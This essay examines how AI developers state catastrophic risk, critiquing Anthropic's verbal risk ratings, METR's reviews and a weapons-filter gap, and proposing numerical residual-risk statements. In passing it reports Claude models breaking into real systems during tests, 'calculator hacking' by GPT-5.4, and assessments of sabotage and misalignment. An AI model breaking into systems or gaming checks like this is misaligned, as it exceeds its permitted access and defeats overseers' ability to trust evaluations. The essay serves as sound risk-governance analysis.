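Numerical risk limits let a developer compare different dangers. A developer that used only capability thresholds might unknowingly accept a thousand times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If it set limits for both in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it could see the imbalance and move staff from biological risks to cyber risks. Publishing the limits also makes it harder for the developer to decide after testing that whatever risk the tests revealed is acceptable, and outsiders can notice if it later raises the limits.

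The main argument against limits on acceptable risk, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Few incidents have happened, so the estimates depend mostly on risk models and expert judgement. The information is also split between developers, who know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. An estimate of 0.03% looks like a measurement even if it averages guesses ranging from 0.001% to 1%.

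A numerical limit also gives a developer a reason to produce a low estimate of risk. One remedy is to ask different experts about different stages of an attack, so that none of them knows how their answer will affect the total. A regulator could also make its own estimates, but that would take a lot of expertise.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a risk limit helps set capability thresholds, and developers base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. For example, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most $100 million a year in cyber damage. Testers already use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If, according to a risk model, an AI able to complete 12 steps would add $30 million and one able to complete 20 would add $100 million, the developer might set its threshold at 16 steps to leave a margin. It can then count the steps each new model completes,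 which takes an afternoon, instead of estimating the damage in dollars. Engineers do something similar when they use a target risk to choose a safety integrity level for a reactor's shutdown system.

If the risk model is wrong, the threshold is wrong too, so the developer has to revise the threshold as real incidents provide better data. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might lead to further tests or a report to the board instead of an automatic ban.

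The compromise is promising for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide data. It doesn't yet help with biological weapons, where there is too little evidence to connect a test score with a probability of harm. The Code of Practice allows this approach but doesn't require it. A developer still has to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which seems hard to do convincingly without some idea of how much risk it means to accept.

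### Ten thousand times a common limit

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, because

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

If an event that would kill everyone has about a 1% chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it is also about 1%. That is roughly 10,000 times the common limit of one in a million a year, and about 100 times the level at which British regulators consider an imposed risk to the public unacceptable.

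Hubinger's estimate is so far above the limit that its exact value hardly matters. If it is 100 times too high, the risk is still about 100 times the limit. Even someone who gives the estimate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and thinks extinction is impossible otherwise, should put the risk over the decade at 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 100,000.

None of this shows that the risk is 1% a year. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold adds that the public will still take a figure from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate. Axios likewise calls such warnings impossible to validate. By contrast, regulators can compare the aviation limit with decades of accident records.

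Gold's objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But it applies equally to any claim that the risk is below one in a million, so it leaves the risk unknown instead of showing that it is small. If the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is for an aircraft manufacturer, an unknown risk of extinction is a serious problem.

The comparison also doesn't show that any existing model exceeds the limit. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about future systems that can improve themselves. The risk would then be uneven over the decade. If all of it fell in the second half, the annual risk would be close to zero now and about 2% in each of the last five years.

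Hubinger's estimate covers all developers together, but a regulator would have to apply a limit to one company or one model. If ten companies each contributed an equal share, each would be about 1,000 times over the limit. But the companies' individual contributions may not sum to the total risk. If the others would build the same dangerous system anyway, any one company could truthfully argue that stopping would change little, and each company's marginal risk could be small while the absolute risk stayed at 1% a year.

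## Anthropic's risk reports and how to state residual risk

Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate. Anthropic states its official estimates of the risk from its own models in words, and since October 2025 it has published enough of them to compare.

### Ten months of ratings

Anthropic's first risk report (2025) was a pilot that assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) widened the assessment to four threats and rated each one.

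| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and similar models | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | AI that automates research and development | "very low" |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "very low but not negligible" |
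| February 2026 | New types of chemical or biological weapon | "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| April 2026 | Overall risk in an update on Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low" |

In April, Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". A scale with so few steps can't show how much the risk rose. If "very low" covers everything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, without leaving the category.

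Anthropic also uses "low" in two ways in the February report. In the summary table it is a step above "very low", but just below the table Anthropic describes the risks from all four threats as "low". This makes it easy to miss a change in a rating. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the rating for automated research "stays" at "low" in the August report. The rating in the February table was "very low", so "low" in August would be a rise.

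### What changed in August

The August report covers 186 pages and defines risk more formally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, quotes the definition. The risk from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, is the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. Each kind of misalignment contributes

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

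This is a sensible definition, and it resembles the expected-harm calculations that researchers have tried for cyberattacks. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the factors in words, not numbers. For example, it says it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across a wide range of situations without the company knowing, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the resulting harm. One reader might take these to mean a probability of 0.1% and an 80% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves 0.02% of the potential harm. Another might take them to mean 10% and 60%, which leaves 4%. Both are reasonable readings of the words, but the results differ by a factor of 200.

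Anthropic's risk ratings can also seem inconsistent. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total risk must then be at least "low", because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The two statements are compatible if the total excludes engineered misalignment, and Anthropic does confine its main analysis to misalignment that arises by itself. But that analysis then omits a risk that Anthropic rates higher than the risks it includes.

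Anthropic nevertheless raised the overall rating for misalignment to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. These incidents were evidence that Anthropic's audits could miss serious misbehaviour, which makes any estimate based on those audits less certain. The Next Web therefore draws too sharp a distinction when it interprets the change as a response to uncertainty instead of new evidence.

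More uncertainty can also increase the risk itself, because even a small chance that an estimate is far too low raises the average. Anthropic was therefore right to raise its rating, but a one-word rating can't show whether harm now seems more likely or the company knows less than it thought.

The August report also led Anthropic to correct an earlier rating. The report disclosed a gap in the filters that are supposed to block help with weapons. According to the blog post, the gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and The Next Web reports that 133 million contractor chats ran without the filters. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post, that rating covered known types of chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had listed the filters among the main protections against that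 threat.

Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to want such weapons, so the gap may have done no harm. Still, anyone who relied on the February rating was relying on a protection that was partly switched off. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for revealing problems it didn't have to disclose.

### How people read "very low"

Intelligence analysts found long ago that people read different odds into the same words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, later recalled telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

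Defining a probability term does not ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the intended probabilities. The answers varied widely and tended towards the middle of the scale, even when people could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the term in each sentence brought answers closer to the intended meaning.

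Official scales also assign very different probabilities to similar terms. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%. On a European medicine leaflet, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. A reader who applies the first scale to a risk report could accept a risk 2,000 times higher than a reader who applies the second.

Anthropic calls the misalignment risk "low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call it "medium", but notes that Anthropic has no strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium". They may disagree about Claude, or only about what "medium" means, and readers can't tell which from the ratings alone. The FAA avoids this confusion in aviation by attaching a number to each term.

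### A right answer with a weak argument

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. In May 2026 it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic feared that AI could accelerate research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals might end up doing much of the research themselves. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

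Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before replacing researchers.

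METR would probably have rejected the "very low" conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

The argument is worth criticizing even if its conclusion was right, because a method that can't detect danger will still be right when there is none. A smoke alarm without a battery is correctly silent until there is a fire. Suppose a staff survey gives a reassuring result 90% of the time when a model can't automate research, and 80% of the time when it can. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 53% confident, after a reassuring result, that the model can't automate research. If the company repeats the survey for its next model,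 the result will probably be reassuring again, whatever that model can do.

A conclusion about the risk from an AI model may become false when the company trains its next model, so the argument for it has to be good enough for people to detect the change. Mathematicians can be more relaxed about their arguments because a true theorem stays true. The Unbalanced Group Theorem, for example, was true even though a published proof of it was wrong.

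Besides checking the argument, somebody has to compare its conclusion with outside evidence and ask whether the conclusion would have been different if the risk had been high. February's reasoning about known weapons could have been flawless and still given the wrong rating, because a reviewer who reads only the argument can't see whether the filters are on.

METR has reached verdicts similar to the one on automated research elsewhere. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found weak reasoning in several places. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's October review of the misalignment section also questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. These reviews support the ratings so far, but they give less reason to trust a future rating that no outsider has checked.

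A shared risk rating can also hide a more important disagreement about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepts Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July as low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the acceleration had not quite reached that point.

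Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster, which is a fair concern if the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The October review had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

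### Who owns the remaining risk

People in other industries have learned how dangerous it is to accept a weak argument for a comforting conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger it should have revealed.

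Britain's armed forces have since appointed "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. If the risk is no longer tolerable, a duty holder must act and can stop the flying.

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also requires someone to accept the risk that remains. A project records each hazard, the measures against it, evidence that those measures work and formal acceptance of the remaining risk. A more senior official must accept a greater risk, and acceptance must come before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For the more serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree.

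The standard combines severity and probability in one table. A hazard that could kill someone counts as at least a "medium" risk even in the lowest probability category, unless engineers eliminate it. Under that rule, none of Anthropic's catastrophic risks could be rated "low" or "very low". Anthropic can define its own scale, so its ratings aren't wrong, but a military engineer could easily misread them.

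Anthropic accepts risk much less formally. In February it judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that continuing to develop AI keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. The company itself estimated the risk, valued the benefits of its own existence and accepted the result on behalf of everyone else. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

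### What a reader needs to know

A useful statement of residual risk has ten parts:

1. the harm and its severity
2. the systems covered
3. the period
4. the probability, or a range
5. the confidence in that figure
6. the assumptions
7. the evidence
8. the limit for comparison
9. the person who accepted the risk
10. the events that would reopen the assessment

Anthropic does well on some of these. For example, the February report partly quantifies severity by prioritizing sabotage that would increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly half. That is clearer than "severe", but the added risk depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. If the chance of such sabotage is 1 in 1,000 and the original likelihood of catastrophe was 10%, as in Hubinger's estimate, the sabotage risk adds 1 in 20,000. If the original likelihood was 0.1%, it adds 1 in 2 million. "Very low" could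 describe the chance of sabotage or either of these much smaller added risks.

Anthropic also considers both the marginal risk from its own models and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but one word in the summary table can't show both.

The period that a risk rating covers is harder to define. Anthropic completed the main draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finalized the report on 26 October. By then it had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the rating didn't cover. The August 2026 report covers the situation up to 15 July. Readers also need to know how far ahead the harm might occur, because sabotage of safety research this year could contribute to a disaster several years later.

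The pilot better explained what would require revisiting the assessment. Anthropic specified when its conclusions would apply to a later model. It also named the main grounds for its rating, such as Opus 4's limited abilities and its similarity to older models, and warned that the risk could increase substantially if any one of them became substantially weaker.

OpenAI stated risk differently when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability. It lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added the extra safeguards as a precaution. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's approach defines severity and the threshold for action more precisely than Anthropic's reports do.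 But "High" describes what the system can do before safeguards, so readers can't tell from it how much risk remains afterwards. Anthropic at least tries to rate that remaining risk.

For milder failures, OpenAI has published numerical forecasts and checked them. Its forecast of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was about twenty times too low. Readers can see that error because the forecast was a number, but they can't check a risk described only as "very low" in the same way.

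### One rating rewritten

The February rating for known chemical and biological weapons is a good example to rewrite because readers now know what went wrong. The middle column shows what Anthropic's summary table contained, and the right-hand column shows a fuller version with invented numbers.

| Part | February summary | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and severity | Catastrophic harm by individuals or small groups with limited resources | An attack that kills at least 1,000 people (illustrative) and would not have succeeded without help from the models |
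| Systems | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The same models, including use by staff and contractors |
| Period | None given | Help that the models give in the next six months (illustrative), and attacks within three years of that help (illustrative) |
| Probability | "Very low but not negligible" | About 1 in 20,000 (illustrative), with a range from 1 in 1 million (illustrative) to 1 in 1,000 (illustrative) |
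| Confidence | None given | The experts are 80% sure (illustrative) that the range is right; this is a judgement, not a statistical confidence level |
| Assumptions | Not listed separately | Filters cover all use of Opus 4.6 except by vetted users; nobody has stolen either model |
| Evidence | Tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and attempts to defeat the safeguards | The same, plus checks that the filters are running on every route to Opus 4.6 |
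| Limit | None given | 1 in 10,000 for the period (illustrative) |
| Accepted by | Nobody named | A named executive, after an outside review |
| Reopened by | No stated trigger, but continuous monitoring for new ways around the safeguards | A new way around the safeguards, any route without filters, a more capable model, or the end of the six months (illustrative) |

The central estimate uses the formula for flawed arguments to allow for a failed assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the filters work as described, but there is a 4% chance of an unnoticed gap that would raise it to 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 20,000, and the possible gap accounts for four-fifths of it. Checking the filters would reduce the estimate much more than further tests of the model's knowledge.

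The executive's decision is also harder than the word "low" suggests. The central estimate is half the limit, but the top of the range is ten times the limit, and an executive who accepts the risk is personally accepting that possibility.

A statement like this wouldn't have revealed the gap in the filters by itself, but it would have given somebody a specific claim to check. The rating would have become invalid as soon as the gap was discovered, so Anthropic could have withdrawn it the day it learned of the problem instead of waiting for its next report.

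### Would numbers mislead?

Anthropic explained in the pilot that it avoided numbers because nobody understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. According to Mowshowitz, it wrote much the same about automated research in August. The objections to numerical limits apply here too. "Very low" sounds more like a judgement than a figure such as 1 in 20,000, which can look like a measurement. The company also has a reason to keep the figure low, and newspapers would probably print it without the range.

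But disagreement among experts only prevents the company from publishing a single agreed number. If five experts give estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 500, the company can publish all five. Readers would learn that the experts disagree by a factor of 2,000, which is more informative than a word all five would accept. If the experts agree only that the probability is below 1%, the company can publish that as an upper limit. A nearly 1% chance of a catastrophe is alarming, and readers should know if the evidence can't rule it out.

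Sometimes the company doesn't have enough evidence to support even an upper limit. It can then say that it doesn't know, and explain what evidence would help. For the threat from new kinds of weapon, it is unclear whether "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" is an estimate or an admission of ignorance. If the uncertainty is so large that the risk might be high, the company shouldn't begin with "low".

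Probability estimates for catastrophes are also hard to check, because a forecast of 1 in 20,000 is compatible with almost any record in which the catastrophe hasn't happened. But companies can make checkable forecasts about smaller events that bear on the same risk. In February, for example, Anthropic could have estimated the chance that it would discover a serious gap in its weapons filters before the next report. If it had written 2%, readers would have had good reason in August to doubt its other estimates too.
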